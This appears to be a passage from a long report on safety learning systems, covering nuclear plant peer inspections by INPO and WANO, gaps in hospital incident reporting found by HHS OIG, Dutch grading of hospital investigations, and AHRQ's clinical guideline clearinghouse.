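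In 2003, after about two decades of inspecting plants, INPO began dedicated visits to look for this kind of leak and corrosion, which suggests that its general inspections had not been thorough enough. An inspector can confirm that a plant has a corrosion programme, with a procedure and trained staff, and still not learn that the staff are leaving acid on the lid, so inspections have to include the steel itself.

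The NRC had also inspected Davis-Besse less and asked fewer questions because it regarded the plant as a good performer, GAO found in 2004. INPO has since moved toward giving less scrutiny to plants that seem to perform well. Since 2021 it has alternated full reviews, by 18 to 25 people, with smaller visits that start with a team of four and grow if the plant looks weak. Between visits, its staff watch each plant's data for signs of decline. This spares good plants a lot of disruption and leaves more time for weak ones, but it depends on INPO correctly identifying the weak ones.

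According to the IAEA's *Best practices in the utilization and dissemination of operating experience* (2008), most investigations of nuclear events turn up earlier experience that could have prevented them. Hindsight inflates this finding somewhat, because investigators know which old report to look for, while a plant manager had many reports and no way of telling which one described the next accident.

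### Abroad, mostly without the inspections

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extends INPO's approach to other countries by collecting event reports and sending teams of peers to inspect plants. Operators founded it in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, and INPO runs one of its four regional centres, with members from Canada to China. INPO passes foreign reports to American plants and American lessons abroad, although US export controls have recently limited what it can send.

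National authorities report significant events through a separate channel, now called the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. No inspectors check what other countries do with these reports.

The International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA, examined this system in *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (IAEA, 2008). The group believed that only a few per cent of the reports had led to specific action in another country. It acknowledged that its data were limited, and the figure may be too low because so few countries reported what they had done. The group also criticized this lack of reporting, noting that the system had no set procedure for telling the sender, or anyone else, that a lesson had led to a change.

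INSAG, the IAEA's safety advisory group, found faults at nearly every step of the reporting system. Each country decided what to send, and many sent only events that had already affected safety, so the system seldom received reports of near misses and minor faults. Some countries failed to report valuable experience, and the group thought fear of looking bad might be one reason. Reports often left out causes or remedies, and questions to the sender could go unanswered. Some countries acted on a report while others, for no obvious reason, did not. INSAG wanted the system to select reports by the importance of the lesson rather than of the event, and it wanted every country to report back on what it had changed.

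The number of reports remained small. From 2012 to 2014 the system received about 240 reports, according to IAEA/NEA's *Nuclear power plant operating experience*. The world has some 440 power reactors, so that is about one report a year for every five or six reactors. It seems very unlikely that so few events held a useful lesson.

The IAEA sends teams to inspect plants, but only by invitation. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plant Safety Issues* found in the early 1990s that the host country chose the reactor, that 15% of the world's reactors had ever had a visit, and that there was little follow-up on whether plants had fixed the faults. A country that chooses which plant to show is likely to choose a good one, so the visits probably missed the plants that most needed them.

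The comparison with INPO is imperfect because American utilities share a language, a regulator and an insurer. Even so, the governments' system had much the same information as INPO, and it led to little visible action. The obvious difference is that nobody followed up to ask what had been done in response.

### Who should see the grades

INPO does not publish its grades or inspection reports. It argues that plant staff talk frankly only because they trust inspectors to keep what they hear private and use it constructively. When it circulates a lesson from an inspection, it removes the site's name. WANO likewise shares its event reports only with members. INSAG accepted that confidentiality can make the exchange more useful, but urged WANO to give regulators the main safety lessons.

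Critics have long objected that people living near a plant cannot find out how the industry rates it. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued to obtain INPO safety reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make such material public. The public can see the NRC's own inspection findings, but these show whether a plant complies with the rules, while INPO's grades are meant to measure how well people run it.

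The case for secrecy is strong for interviews, because a control room operator who describes a supervisor's bad habits needs similar protection to a pilot who admits a mistake. The case is weaker for the grade, which identifies no individual, so keeping it secret protects a company. Still, if INPO published grades immediately, investors and lawyers would use them. Utilities would then have good reason to contest every 3 instead of fixing the problems behind it, and the pressure they now face in private might well shift to the inspectors.

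The grades could instead be published after ten or fifteen years, when they could do little commercial damage. Researchers could then test whether plants with poor grades went on to have serious events more often. They could also look up what grade Davis-Besse had while the acid was eating through its lid.

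## Hospital incident reporting: what is captured, investigated and changed

Hospitals record most of what happens to a patient, including drugs, test results, operations and nurses' observations. Reviewers can later find harm in those records that nobody reported. Hospitals can therefore use the records as an independent sample, which aviation had for only one airport, to measure how much their incident repositories miss.

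The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice reviewed patient records to estimate harm in hospitals nationwide. The more recent review covered 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018, all on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Reviewers found 299 harm events in their records. HHS OIG (2022) estimated that a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered at least one such event, and that better care could have prevented 43% of the events.

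A harm event here means any harm caused by medical care, ranging from a temporary problem that needed treatment to death. It need not involve a mistake, which matters a great deal for what staff report.

### Half the harm missing

In 2023 HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems, or any other systems they used to monitor harm, had captured each event. Hospitals answered for 266 of the 299 events. HHS OIG published the results in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the breakdown. The systems had captured 94 events (35%) and missed 49%, and HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%. The capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%. Five years had passed since the events, so some hospitals may also have lost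 track of reports that staff did file.

Hospitals were about as likely to miss an event with lasting or grave consequences as one whose effects were temporary. They missed harm from surgery and other procedures more often than other harm. Teaching hospitals missed more than other hospitals, perhaps because they provide more complex care.

Fear of blame, which shaped the design of aviation reporting, hardly appears among the reasons hospitals gave. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists them:

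- In 46% of the missed events, staff did not consider what happened to be harm. They saw it as a known complication or side effect.
- In 20%, they could not distinguish it from the patient's illness.
- In 16%, the hospital did not normally record that kind of event. (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%.)
- In 8%, the hospital's systems should have captured the event and did not.
- In 4%, the harm appeared only after the patient had gone home.

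Hospitals explaining to a government watchdog why incidents went unreported may not mention that staff were afraid. A 2025 review, *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*, found that punitive workplaces, heavy workloads and a lack of feedback all discouraged reporting. Still, the hospitals' most common explanation is plausible, and a promise of immunity would not address it, because a nurse who sees a bleed as an ordinary side effect of a blood thinner does not think there is anything to report.

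The hospitals have a point, because better care could not have prevented most of the events, and staff who reported every bout of nausea after an anaesthetic would have less time for patients. But a hospital cannot know which complications it could prevent until it has investigated some of them. If it doesn't count them, it also won't notice when a known complication becomes twice as common.

### From a captured event to a changed practice

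HHS OIG had enough information on 48 of the 94 captured events to see what the hospital did next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48, only about a third, and 11 of those investigations led to an improvement such as staff training or closer monitoring. Some press accounts compare the 17 with all 94, which makes the hospitals look worse than the evidence allows, because OIG lacked the information to tell what happened after the other 46. Hospitals' reasons for not investigating were much like their reasons for not reporting: the harm was not preventable, it was a known risk, or staff already knew the cause and had dealt with it.

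Hospitals must also report some events to outside authorities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires them to report certain infections to a national network, and about half the states require reports of certain serious events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that these rules covered 15 of the 94 captured events and that hospitals had reported five of those 15.

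Hospitals did better with infections, reporting four of the nine that should have gone to the national network. States should have received reports of eight events but received only one, about a patient with permanent brain damage from bleeding caused by a drug for blood clots. Two events should have been reported to both the network and a state. The seven events for which states received no report included two deaths and two cases of permanent harm. One of the patients who died had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. When HHS OIG asked about that case, the hospital's staff could not say whether they had reported it.

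Confusion probably explains part of the failure to report. One hospital did not report a gut infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but HHS OIG's physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. That mistake favoured the hospital. The hospitals already knew about all fifteen events. Fifteen is too few to estimate a national rate with any confidence, but enough to show that a legal duty to report does not by itself ensure that hospitals report.

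### How much had changed since 2012

HHS OIG had done a similar study of patients discharged in October 2008, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

| | Patients discharged in 2008 | Patients discharged in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events traced | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Investigated, where known | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 |
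| Led to a change, where known | 5 of 40 | 11 of 48 |

The capture rate seems to have more than doubled, but the earlier study counted only incident reporting systems, while the later one also counted other kinds of surveillance. In the later study, reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring, such as automatic alerts for sepsis, flagged 40%. Incident reports apparently flagged fewer than either. If so, they flagged at most 37 of the 266 events, or 14%, the same share as ten years earlier. This bound is rough because someone who finds an event in a patient's record may then file a report about it. Still, it is quite possible that staff reported no more of the harm in 2018 than in 2008, and that all the improvement came from methods that don't depend on anyone deciding to report.

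The reasons events go unreported may also have changed. In the earlier study, hospital administrators said that 28% of the missed events were of a kind that staff usually reported. In the later study, only 8% of the missed events were ones that the hospital's own systems should have caught. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that hospitals have become better at capturing the events they intend to capture, and that most of the harm still missed is harm they do not try to capture.

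The later study found fewer investigations but more changes than the earlier one. The numbers are small, and the later study may have counted more minor changes. In both studies, most captured events led to no identifiable change. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* (2025), an overview of this work, calls the later results "similar" to the earlier ones but acknowledges that hospitals may have become better at capturing harm.

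### Every fall and no fluid overload

The 2012 study also broke down the captured events by type, so readers can calculate a capture rate for each kind of harm. These are some of the more common kinds, with falls added for contrast.

| Harm event | Found in records | Captured by the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Early-stage pressure ulcer (bedsore) | 19 | 5 |
| Delirium or other mental change from medication | 29 | 7 |
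| Excessive bleeding from medication | 15 | 2 |
| Low blood sugar from medication | 17 | 2 |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |
| All harm events | 293 | 40 |

Falls made up under 2% of the harm but more than 12% of the reports. Fluid overload, which made up 8% of the harm, did not appear in the reports. Hospitals reported all five falls in the sample. Five is a small number, but if hospitals reported falls at the same 14% rate as harm in general, the chance of their reporting all five would be about 1 in 20,000.

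A fall is easier to recognize and report than fluid overload. It happens at one moment, often with a witness, and hospitals train staff to report it. The incident report that HHS OIG printed as an example describes a patient's fall in a bathroom. Fluid overload builds up over hours, often in patients who are already short of breath, and it can happen without any one nurse or doctor doing anything that looks wrong.

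Hospitals tended to miss events that began undramatically, even when the harm was severe. They captured only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The 16 they missed included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood thinners, and a death from septic shock.

Of the 34 administrators HHS OIG interviewed, 22 said that under-reporting gave them an inaccurate picture of harm, and some worried that it drew money towards falls and away from harder problems such as blood clots. Yet all 34 relied on incident reports to decide what to work on. None of their hospitals kept a list of the events that staff had to report.

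What a repository captures also depends on who reports. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015), a research review, cites studies in which doctors, especially surgeons, avoided reporting because they feared lawsuits, regarded error as an unavoidable part of medicine, or saw the system as a way for managers to control them. Doctors were more willing to report to a system that their own department ran. A repository made up mostly of nurses' reports will therefore hold a lot about falls, pressure sores and drug rounds, but little about wrong diagnoses or doubtful decisions to operate.

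A repository can also receive very few reports from a whole part of a health service. In England, general practices deal with far more patients than hospitals do. *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?* reports that general practices sent the national repository 8,383 incidents in the year to September 2017, or about one per practice. The repository received more than a million reports a year from all sources.

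### An English hospital compares two methods

*Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari et al., 2007) found figures similar to the American ones at a large English hospital. The study reviewed the case notes for 1,006 admissions between January and May 2004, then looked for the same patients in the hospital's routine incident reports.

The two methods together found 324 incidents. Of these, 270 appeared only in the case notes, 21 only in the incident reports, and 33 in both. The reporting system had therefore caught 54, or 17%. It did worse with harmful incidents, picking up six of the 110 admissions that involved harm.

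Because the two sources overlap, one can also estimate how many incidents neither caught. The reporting system held 33 of the 303 incidents in the case notes, or 11%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, then its 54 reports imply a total of

$$\frac{303 \times 54}{33} \approx 496,$$

which leaves about 170 that appear in neither source. This assumes that an incident in the notes is no likelier than any other to prompt a report. In practice it probably is likelier, since an obvious incident is easier both to write down and to report, so the true total is probably higher still.

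The 21 incidents that appeared only in reports show that case notes are incomplete too. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a similar Dutch comparison, notes that routine record review is slow and expensive, does not give hospitals information as events happen, and often comes too late to question the people involved. A hospital could review a random sample of records every few months to find out what its reports leave out, but it would still need the reports to find out why things went wrong.

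### Whether reporting makes patients safer

A repository that misses most harm could still help reduce harm. Stavropoulou and colleagues looked for evidence of this in research from 1999 to early 2014 and found 43 relevant studies. Eight compared incident reporting with other ways of detecting harm, such as reviewing charts, and gave no strong evidence that reporting worked better. The other 35 examined the effects of reporting.

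The reviewers sorted these effects using a distinction from the study of organisations. In *single-loop learning*, people correct an error but keep their aims and assumptions, as when a ward moves two similar-looking drugs to separate shelves. In *double-loop learning*, the error leads them to change their aims and assumptions too, as when a hospital asks why its nurses are always hurrying when they fetch drugs, and changes how it staffs wards. The reviewers found some evidence of single-loop learning, but little evidence of double-loop learning or that patients came to less harm.

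Reporting may still be useful, but few hospitals have measured harm before and after by any method other than counting reports. Health services widely adopted these systems after 1999 based on aviation's example, and 15 years later that example was still the main argument for them. The review also cites an estimate that filling in the forms took the equivalent of 1,184 full-time staff in the British health service.

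The review suggests that reporting might do more good if there were clear criteria for what counts as an incident, if clinical teams rather than a central department owned the process, and if reporting were part of a wider safety programme. It does not list collecting more reports as a condition, and it is unclear how hospitals could get more. In a 2012 Cochrane review of ways to persuade staff to report more, Parmelli and colleagues found so few studies, with such weak designs, that they could not recommend any method.

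England provides the largest test of whether more reports go with safer care. Its National Reporting and Learning System, set up in 2003, received 612,414 reports in the six months to March 2012, about 1% of which concerned severe harm or death. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) compared hospitals' reporting rates with other measures of their performance. Hospitals that reported more had neither lower death rates nor more satisfied patients, but they faced fewer legal claims. These results give little support to regulators, who were using the reports to judge hospitals, or to the official view that frequent reporting is a sign of good care. However, death rates are a blunt measure and could miss a real difference in safety.

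England shut that system down in 2024 and replaced it with Learn from Patient Safety Events. The new service sorts events differently, so a rise or fall in the figures across the changeover is not evidence of a change in safety. Like the old system, it depends on staff choosing to report.

In America, 27% of Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and 25% did in October 2018. HHS OIG warns against comparing the two figures directly, because both its methods and the patients had changed. But if a decade of incident reporting had greatly reduced harm, the difference would probably be larger.

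### A national repository that hospitals hesitate to use

Most of these American reports never left the hospital. Congress tried to change that in 2005 with a law that created Patient Safety Organizations, which receive incident reports from hospitals in confidence, analyse them and return advice. They can also pass data to a national network of databases so that hospitals can learn from each other. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal agency, oversees the programme.

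Twenty years later, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme had helped some hospitals but had "fallen short" as a means of national learning. One obstacle it describes is that hospitals define harm so differently that analysts struggle to combine their reports or follow national trends. Another is that some hospitals withhold data because they are unsure that the law will keep it confidential. NASA's system gives pilots a short list of conditions and a stamped strip of paper as proof of their report, whereas the statute's protection for hospitals was still uncertain.

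HHS OIG also found that the organizations had not meaningfully involved patients and families, and had made little use of newer technology such as AI to work around the problems with the data. Patients could report harm that appeared after discharge, which ward staff usually don't know about. AHRQ accepted all four of the resulting recommendations.

Acceptance may not lead to action. AHRQ had published standard definitions and forms by 2010. In 2012 HHS OIG recommended that AHRQ and CMS draw up a list of events for staff to report, and both agreed. In 2025 HHS OIG again found that definitions varied widely between hospitals and again asked the two agencies to align them. It also asked CMS to have hospital inspectors prioritize the rule requiring hospitals to track harm and act on it. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG closed that recommendation in November 2025 as unimplemented.

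Inspectors are the obvious people to carry out a follow-up check. In 2012 the private bodies that accredit most American hospitals told HHS OIG that their inspectors would not normally examine a reporting system unless something else had already gone wrong. A hospital could present its reporting system as proof of good practice, but it could also choose other evidence.

### Poor statistics, good prompts

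Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in airlines and hospitals, argues that much of this criticism judges incident reports by the wrong standard. In his view, health care copied the visible part of aviation's system, collecting reports, but not the investigators who act on them. It then used the reports as statistics, for which they are unsuited, and kept trying to collect more of them in more detail.

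Macrae argues that an incident report should start an inquiry. If a patient receives another patient's drug, that alone is reason to find out how it happened. The report needs little detail, since early accounts are often wrong and the investigation will supply better ones. Reporting bias also matters less, and can even help. When an airline alerts its staff to a worrying problem, they look out for it and report it more often, which makes the trend unreliable but gives investigators more cases to learn from. Macrae recommends that hospitals ask for specific kinds of event, revise the list as they learn, and stop using incident reports to count common falls. A hospital that keeps receiving reports of the same problem is learning too little from them, even though its staff report readily.

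The contents of American reports fit this view. All 19 complete forms that HHS OIG obtained in its earlier study included the date, place and type of event, but only 10 included any information about contributing factors. The forms were adequate for prompting an inquiry but not as analysis.

Macrae is right that an unrepresentative report can lead to a valuable investigation, but this applies only to kinds of harm that generate some reports, so selection bias remains a problem. Hospitals captured none of the 24 cases of fluid overload, so there was no report to prompt an inquiry. Someone has to look for that sort of harm in the records. Macrae's suggestion that hospitals ask for specific events would help if they knew what to ask for, but that also requires a sample from outside the reporting system.

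Some researchers also think that he gives up too soon on reading reports in bulk. In a published reply, *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a group that had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from English and Welsh primary care agreed that more reports alone would not cure under-reporting. But the group argued that careful analysis of the reports could still yield lessons, and that health services could seek reports from particular professions. The two positions are compatible, because someone who reads 50,000 reports may discover a new kind of failure without being able to tell how common it is.

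If incident reports are prompts for action, evaluations should measure what happens after them. The American evidence is discouraging, with 17 investigations for 48 captured events. But unlike in the Netherlands, nobody was systematically checking whether those hospitals investigated.

### Dutch inspectors grade the investigations

Dutch hospitals must report and investigate sentinel events, the most serious class of incident. From July 2013 the national Health and Youth Care Inspectorate graded every investigation. In *Learning from incidents in healthcare*, its inspectors Leistikow, Mulder and colleagues wrote that reporting systems were overwhelmed with reports and produced few useful recommendations, so the inspectorate would focus on how well each hospital learned and leave the solutions to the hospital.

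The inspectors used a 25-item form to check, for example, whether the investigators were independent, had asked "why" often enough to reach underlying causes and had sought the family's account, and whether the proposed remedies addressed the causes. The score was the percentage of applicable items that the hospital had dealt with adequately, with unclear items counted as inadequate.

De Kam, Kok and colleagues (2020), in *How incident reporting systems can stimulate social and participative learning*, analysed the scores of 4,667 investigations from all 96 Dutch hospitals up to March 2019. They grouped hospitals by their average score in the first year, including only the 80 that had reported at least three events that year.

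| Hospitals, by first-year score | Score at the start | Score in early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20 | 58.6% | 88.8% |
| Middle 40 | 67.3% | 87.4% |
| Highest 20 | 79.8% | 90.0% |

Part of the lowest group's rise is probably recovery from an unlucky first year, as with INPO's worst equipment. Chance alone would have lowered the highest group's score, but that rose too, by ten points. The average score across all 80 hospitals rose from about 68% to 88%, which chance cannot explain.

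De Kam and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Inspectorate, acknowledge that hospitals may have become better at investigating incidents or only better at writing reports that inspectors liked. Their interviews support both readings. Hospitals trained permanent teams of investigators, who gained experience that a doctor doing an occasional inquiry could not. But the chair of one investigation committee said that the hospital would add whatever the Inspectorate wanted to its checklist, because "we want to score 100 %".

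Attitudes to reporting also seem to have changed. One hospital went from reporting no sentinel events to reporting 12 a year. An inspector recalled that a hospital reporting none had once seemed the best, but said it would now arouse suspicion.

Families also became more involved in investigations. In 2013 investigators did not usually ask patients or relatives for their account, but by 2019 it was normal to do so and to share the findings with them. One doctor said that the hospital had wanted to do this for some time and that pressure from the Inspectorate had helped it to start. But the form recorded only whether investigators had sought the family's input, not whether they had used it. Investigators usually settled the questions before speaking to relatives, and gave more weight to the staff when the two accounts conflicted. One admitted to wondering what the family could add and including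 them for the Inspectorate's sake.

Doctors and nurses on the wards gained little influence. As investigation became a specialised job, the investigators learned a great deal, more than the people whose work had to change. When those people objected to a recommendation, the investigators would correct factual errors but often left the recommendation unchanged. This arrangement resembles the central department that Stavropoulou and colleagues advised against.

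The system was designed to avoid collecting too much and doing too little, but the volume of reports still caused some of that trouble. Hospitals had to investigate every event that was severe enough, even if it taught them nothing new, which left less time for milder incidents that might have taught them more. Inspectors also complained that they wanted to ask what the events had in common and how other hospitals could learn from them, but spent their time scoring the next report.

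Its most serious weakness was in following up after the investigation. Inspectors scored whether a remedy matched the causes and whether the hospital's board had stated how it would carry the remedy out, but not whether anyone did so or whether it worked. Some hospitals lost track of their own recommendations. One investigator said a recommendation had disappeared because a new manager had arrived and nobody remembered it. Another kept all the recommendations in a spreadsheet and asked colleagues about them every three months. This investigator said the yearly meeting with the Inspectorate sometimes reminded the hospital of things it still had to do.

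## Two US health clearinghouses: clinical guidelines and care innovations

After working out what went wrong, American clinicians and managers could look for better practices in two repositories run by AHRQ, the agency that oversees the Patient Safety Organizations. The National Guideline Clearinghouse, open to the public from 1999 to 2018, listed clinical guidelines, or recommendations for diagnosing or treating a condition. The Health Care Innovations Exchange, which ran from 2008 to 2016, listed new ways of organising care, such as a children's hospital's scheme that let families e-mail their paediatrician. Both repositories stopped operating when their federal funding ended.

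### An easy standard and 2,700 guidelines

AHRQ produced its own guidelines until 1996. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), this was politically difficult for an agency that depends on Congress for its budget. In 1997 AHRQ began collecting guidelines written by others, in partnership with the American Medical Association and a trade association of health insurers. ECRI Institute, a non-profit research organisation, ran the collection under contract.

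The National Guideline Clearinghouse's *Inclusion Criteria* required four things of a guideline:

1. It contained systematically developed advice to help clinicians and patients make decisions about care.
2. An organisation, such as a medical society, government agency or health plan, had sponsored it. Guidelines by unsponsored individuals did not qualify.
3. Its developers could document that they had systematically searched and reviewed the published research.
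4. The full text was available in English, and the developers had written, reviewed or revised it within the past five years.

The third condition required only proof that a search and review had taken place. It did not specify how thorough they had to be or how developers should base their advice on the studies. The criteria also did not mention conflicts of interest, although a guideline that recommends a drug can be worth a lot of money to the drug's maker.

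Staff at the National Guideline Clearinghouse accepted submissions, but also checked developers' websites and searched medical databases, according to its *Methods Used to Identify Guidelines for Consideration*. The collection therefore depended less on who chose to contribute than a voluntary incident repository does. *Evaluation of AHRQ's National Guideline Clearinghouse™ (NGC)* (Bieber-Tregear, James and colleagues, 2011) reports that the collection grew from about 250 guidelines in July 1999 to about 2,600 in 2011. Visits to the website rose tenfold, to more than 700,000 a month in 2009.

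By then there were too many guidelines, and their quality was uneven. In 2008 Congress asked for advice on how to develop guidelines properly, and the task went to the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health. Its committee criticised the clearinghouse for offering a "bewildering number" of guidelines without judging their quality. ECRI had identified 25 medical conditions for which the listed guidelines conflicted. Doctors could compare summaries of how conflicting guidelines were developed, but had to decide for themselves which to trust. Some summaries helped little because the clearinghouse accepted "Not stated" as an answer.

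The committee set eight standards for a trustworthy guideline, covering openness about funding and methods, conflicts of interest, panel membership, review of the research, rating of the evidence, clear wording, outside review and updating.

The committee proposed that the clearinghouse remove the weakest guidelines, along with any that gave too little information to judge, and mark how far the rest met the eight standards. It did not want to list only guidelines that met all eight, because for some conditions doctors have nothing better than a mediocre one. The removed guidelines could go into a separate public list, so that people could see why they had been excluded. Inspecting every guideline in depth would have been expensive, so the committee also wanted a new body to certify the organisations that produced them, as England had recently begun to do.

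The committee acknowledged that nobody had yet tested its standards, and it listed among the open questions whether guidelines that met them would improve patients' health.

### What users trusted and what reviewers found

Kung, Miller and Mackowiak tested 130 guidelines, drawn at random from the clearinghouse's website, in *Failure of Clinical Practice Guidelines to Meet Institute of Medicine Standards* (2012). Two reviewers independently screened them against 18 of the Institute of Medicine's 25 detailed requirements. The median guideline met 8 of the 18, or 44%. Fewer than half of the guidelines gave any information about conflicts of interest. Among those that did, 71% of the committee chairs had a conflict. Guidelines published in 2011 did little better than those from 2006.

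The Institute published its standards only in March 2011, so the developers of most of these guidelines could not have been trying to meet them. A low score also does not make a recommendation wrong, because the standards apply to the process, and a panel with poor records can still give good advice. When researchers at the University of Michigan scored 169 cancer guidelines, none met all eight standards, and the average was below three. The lead author still considered some of the guidelines really good and wondered whether the standards were too strict, according to Medical Xpress' *Study finds cancer guidelines do not fully meet IOM standards* (2013).

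The clearinghouse's users were much less critical. AHRQ commissioned Bieber-Tregear and colleagues to evaluate it, and they surveyed more than 9,000 people. Three-quarters of users rated the trustworthiness of the listed guidelines as good or very good, and over 60% thought the entry standard was appropriate. The survey went mainly to subscribers to AHRQ's e-mails, who were more likely than most people to know and like the site.

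In interviews and focus groups, opinions of the clearinghouse varied by profession. Several guideline developers and specialists in medical computing, the groups most familiar with how guidelines are written, said that the entry standard was too loose and that some listed guidelines were not trustworthy. Librarians, policymakers and people who design quality measures generally trusted the contents, and cited AHRQ's sponsorship as a reason. They treated a listing as an endorsement, although the clearinghouse did not judge the guidelines' quality.

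The evaluation asked people how the clearinghouse had influenced their work, but did not measure whether any patient received better care.

### A stricter standard and a smaller collection

AHRQ announced a new entry standard in June 2013 and applied it from June 2014. HMP Global Learning Network's *Guideline Clearinghouse Updates Inclusion Criteria* identifies two main changes. Developers had to assess the benefits and harms of the recommended care and its alternatives. They also had to base the guideline on a systematic review and document the databases, search terms and dates used, the number of studies found and the number kept, the studies' combined findings, and how the evidence led to the recommendations.

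Nix, AHRQ's staff lead for the clearinghouse, reported in *What a difference a year makes* (2015) that many of the guidelines reviewed in the first year had failed, mostly for lack of a systematic review. The synthesis of the evidence was the part most often missing. Submissions fell sharply, and some developers said they could not meet the new standard and stopped taking part. Staff who had been writing summaries spent their time coaching developers instead.

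| Date | Guidelines listed |
|---|---|
| July 1999 | about 250 |
| 2011 | nearly 2,700 |
| June 2015 | 2,403 |
| June 2018 | about 1,400 |

It is hard to say how many guidelines the new standard removed, because those already listed stayed until they reached the five-year age limit. Their developers then had to submit an update that met the new rules. Some guidelines would have dropped out anyway because nobody updated them.

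If the listed guidelines were spread evenly by age, a fifth of them, or about 480, would reach the limit each year. This fits the 486 that Nix described as at risk in 2015. At that rate, about 1,440 would have left over the three years to June 2018. The collection shrank by only about 1,000, so by this rough calculation about 440 new or updated guidelines came in, or some 150 a year. That is roughly a third of the 480 a year needed to keep the collection at its 2015 size.

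Developers could still publish the guidelines that disappeared from the list, and doctors could still follow them. The new standard also rewarded good documentation, as the Dutch inspectors' scoring of hospital investigations did, so a panel that had reviewed the research well but described its work badly would fail. Still, the standard made it harder to list guidelines of the kind jokingly known as BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table", a nickname that Valerie King, a professor of family medicine, mentioned to the Sunlight Foundation's *Explained*.

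### The scorecard that came too late

On 16 November 2017, AHRQ began showing how far individual guidelines met the standards, as the Institute had asked six years earlier. *Developing and testing the agency for healthcare research and quality's national guideline* (Jue, Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) describes the 15-item scorecard, called NEATS. Three items use simple categories to record whether the guideline discloses its funding and whether its panel included several disciplines and an expert in research methods. *Adherence of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Pharmacologic Treatments of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2021 review that applied NEATS to COVID-19 guidelines, explains that reviewers rate the other 12 items from 1 to 5. These include the handling of conflicts of interest, the use of patients' views and the reporting of harms.

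Trained reviewers agreed fairly well with one another, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For each item, at least 80% of the people surveyed considered it a good measure of the Institute's standards. These tests show that the scorecard measures the standards consistently, but not that patients do better under high-scoring guidelines.

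A scorecard with separate ratings is more useful than a single pass mark because a reader can see, for example, that a guideline has an excellent review of the research but an undisclosed sponsor. But AHRQ lost its funding for the clearinghouse, and the site closed on 16 July 2018, eight months after the scorecard's launch. Only about 150 guidelines had scores by then, out of the roughly 1,400 that AAFP's *AHRQ* (2018), an article from the association of American family doctors, counted shortly before the closure.

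AHRQ kept the database and the copyright in the summaries. ECRI, which had written the summaries, told the Sunlight Foundation that it would have to redo much of the work to build a replacement. ECRI soon opened its own site, the ECRI Guidelines Trust, with similar entry rules and a scorecard derived from NEATS. Sender (2019), in *ECRI Institute Guidelines Trust*, recommended the site to fellow librarians but found it much smaller than its predecessor.

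### Whether doctors follow the better recommendations

Improving the listed guidelines would matter little if doctors ignored quality when deciding which to follow. The best-known study of this question, *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998), examined 47 recommendations from ten Dutch national guidelines on common complaints such as sore throat, ankle injuries and high blood pressure. For three months, 61 family doctors filled in a form after each relevant consultation, which gave the researchers 12,880 decisions to compare with the recommendations. Separately, four of the researchers judged each recommendation on attributes such as whether it was controversial, vague or supported by research.

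The doctors followed the recommendations in 61% of decisions overall.

| Feature of the recommendation | Followed if it had the feature | Followed if it did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial, or at odds with doctors' values | 35% | 68% | −33 points |
| Vague | 36% | 67% | −31 points |
| Required a change of routine | 44% | 67% | −23 points |
| Had research evidence behind it | 71% | 57% | +14 points |

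Doctors followed evidence-based recommendations more often, but evidence made less than half as much difference as controversy or vagueness did. This is somewhat more encouraging than the results from the American city departments, which kept ineffective nudges almost as often as effective ones, though convenience mattered in both cases.

The study is less precise than its large number of decisions suggests, because the features belong to the recommendations, and there were only 47 of those, 15 of them supported by research. If a few of the 15 also suited doctors' habits, that could account for much of the 14-point difference. The judges agreed only moderately on which recommendations had which features, and the three most influential features together explained only 17% of the variation in whether doctors complied. The doctors had also volunteered and recorded their own decisions, although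 an observer who sat in with four of them found their records reliable.

Doctors can also comply with a guideline without having adopted it. Grol and colleagues acknowledge that some recommendations probably described what doctors were already willing to do. Because all ten guidelines came from the same careful organisation, the study could not test whether doctors prefer a well-made guideline to a poor one, the choice that users of the American clearinghouse faced.

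A later study confirmed the importance of several of these features. But in *A study of guidelines for respiratory tract infections and their references* (Tyrstrup, André and colleagues, 2020), the features failed to predict which of three Swedish guidelines doctors would follow. The guideline on tonsillitis was the clearest and simplest. It laid out the decision in a flowchart, required no new skills, and told doctors to test for streptococcus only in patients with at least three of a short list of signs. The guideline on chest infections was the vaguest. Yet interviews with 29 family doctors suggested that they followed the tonsillitis guideline least and the chest guideline well.

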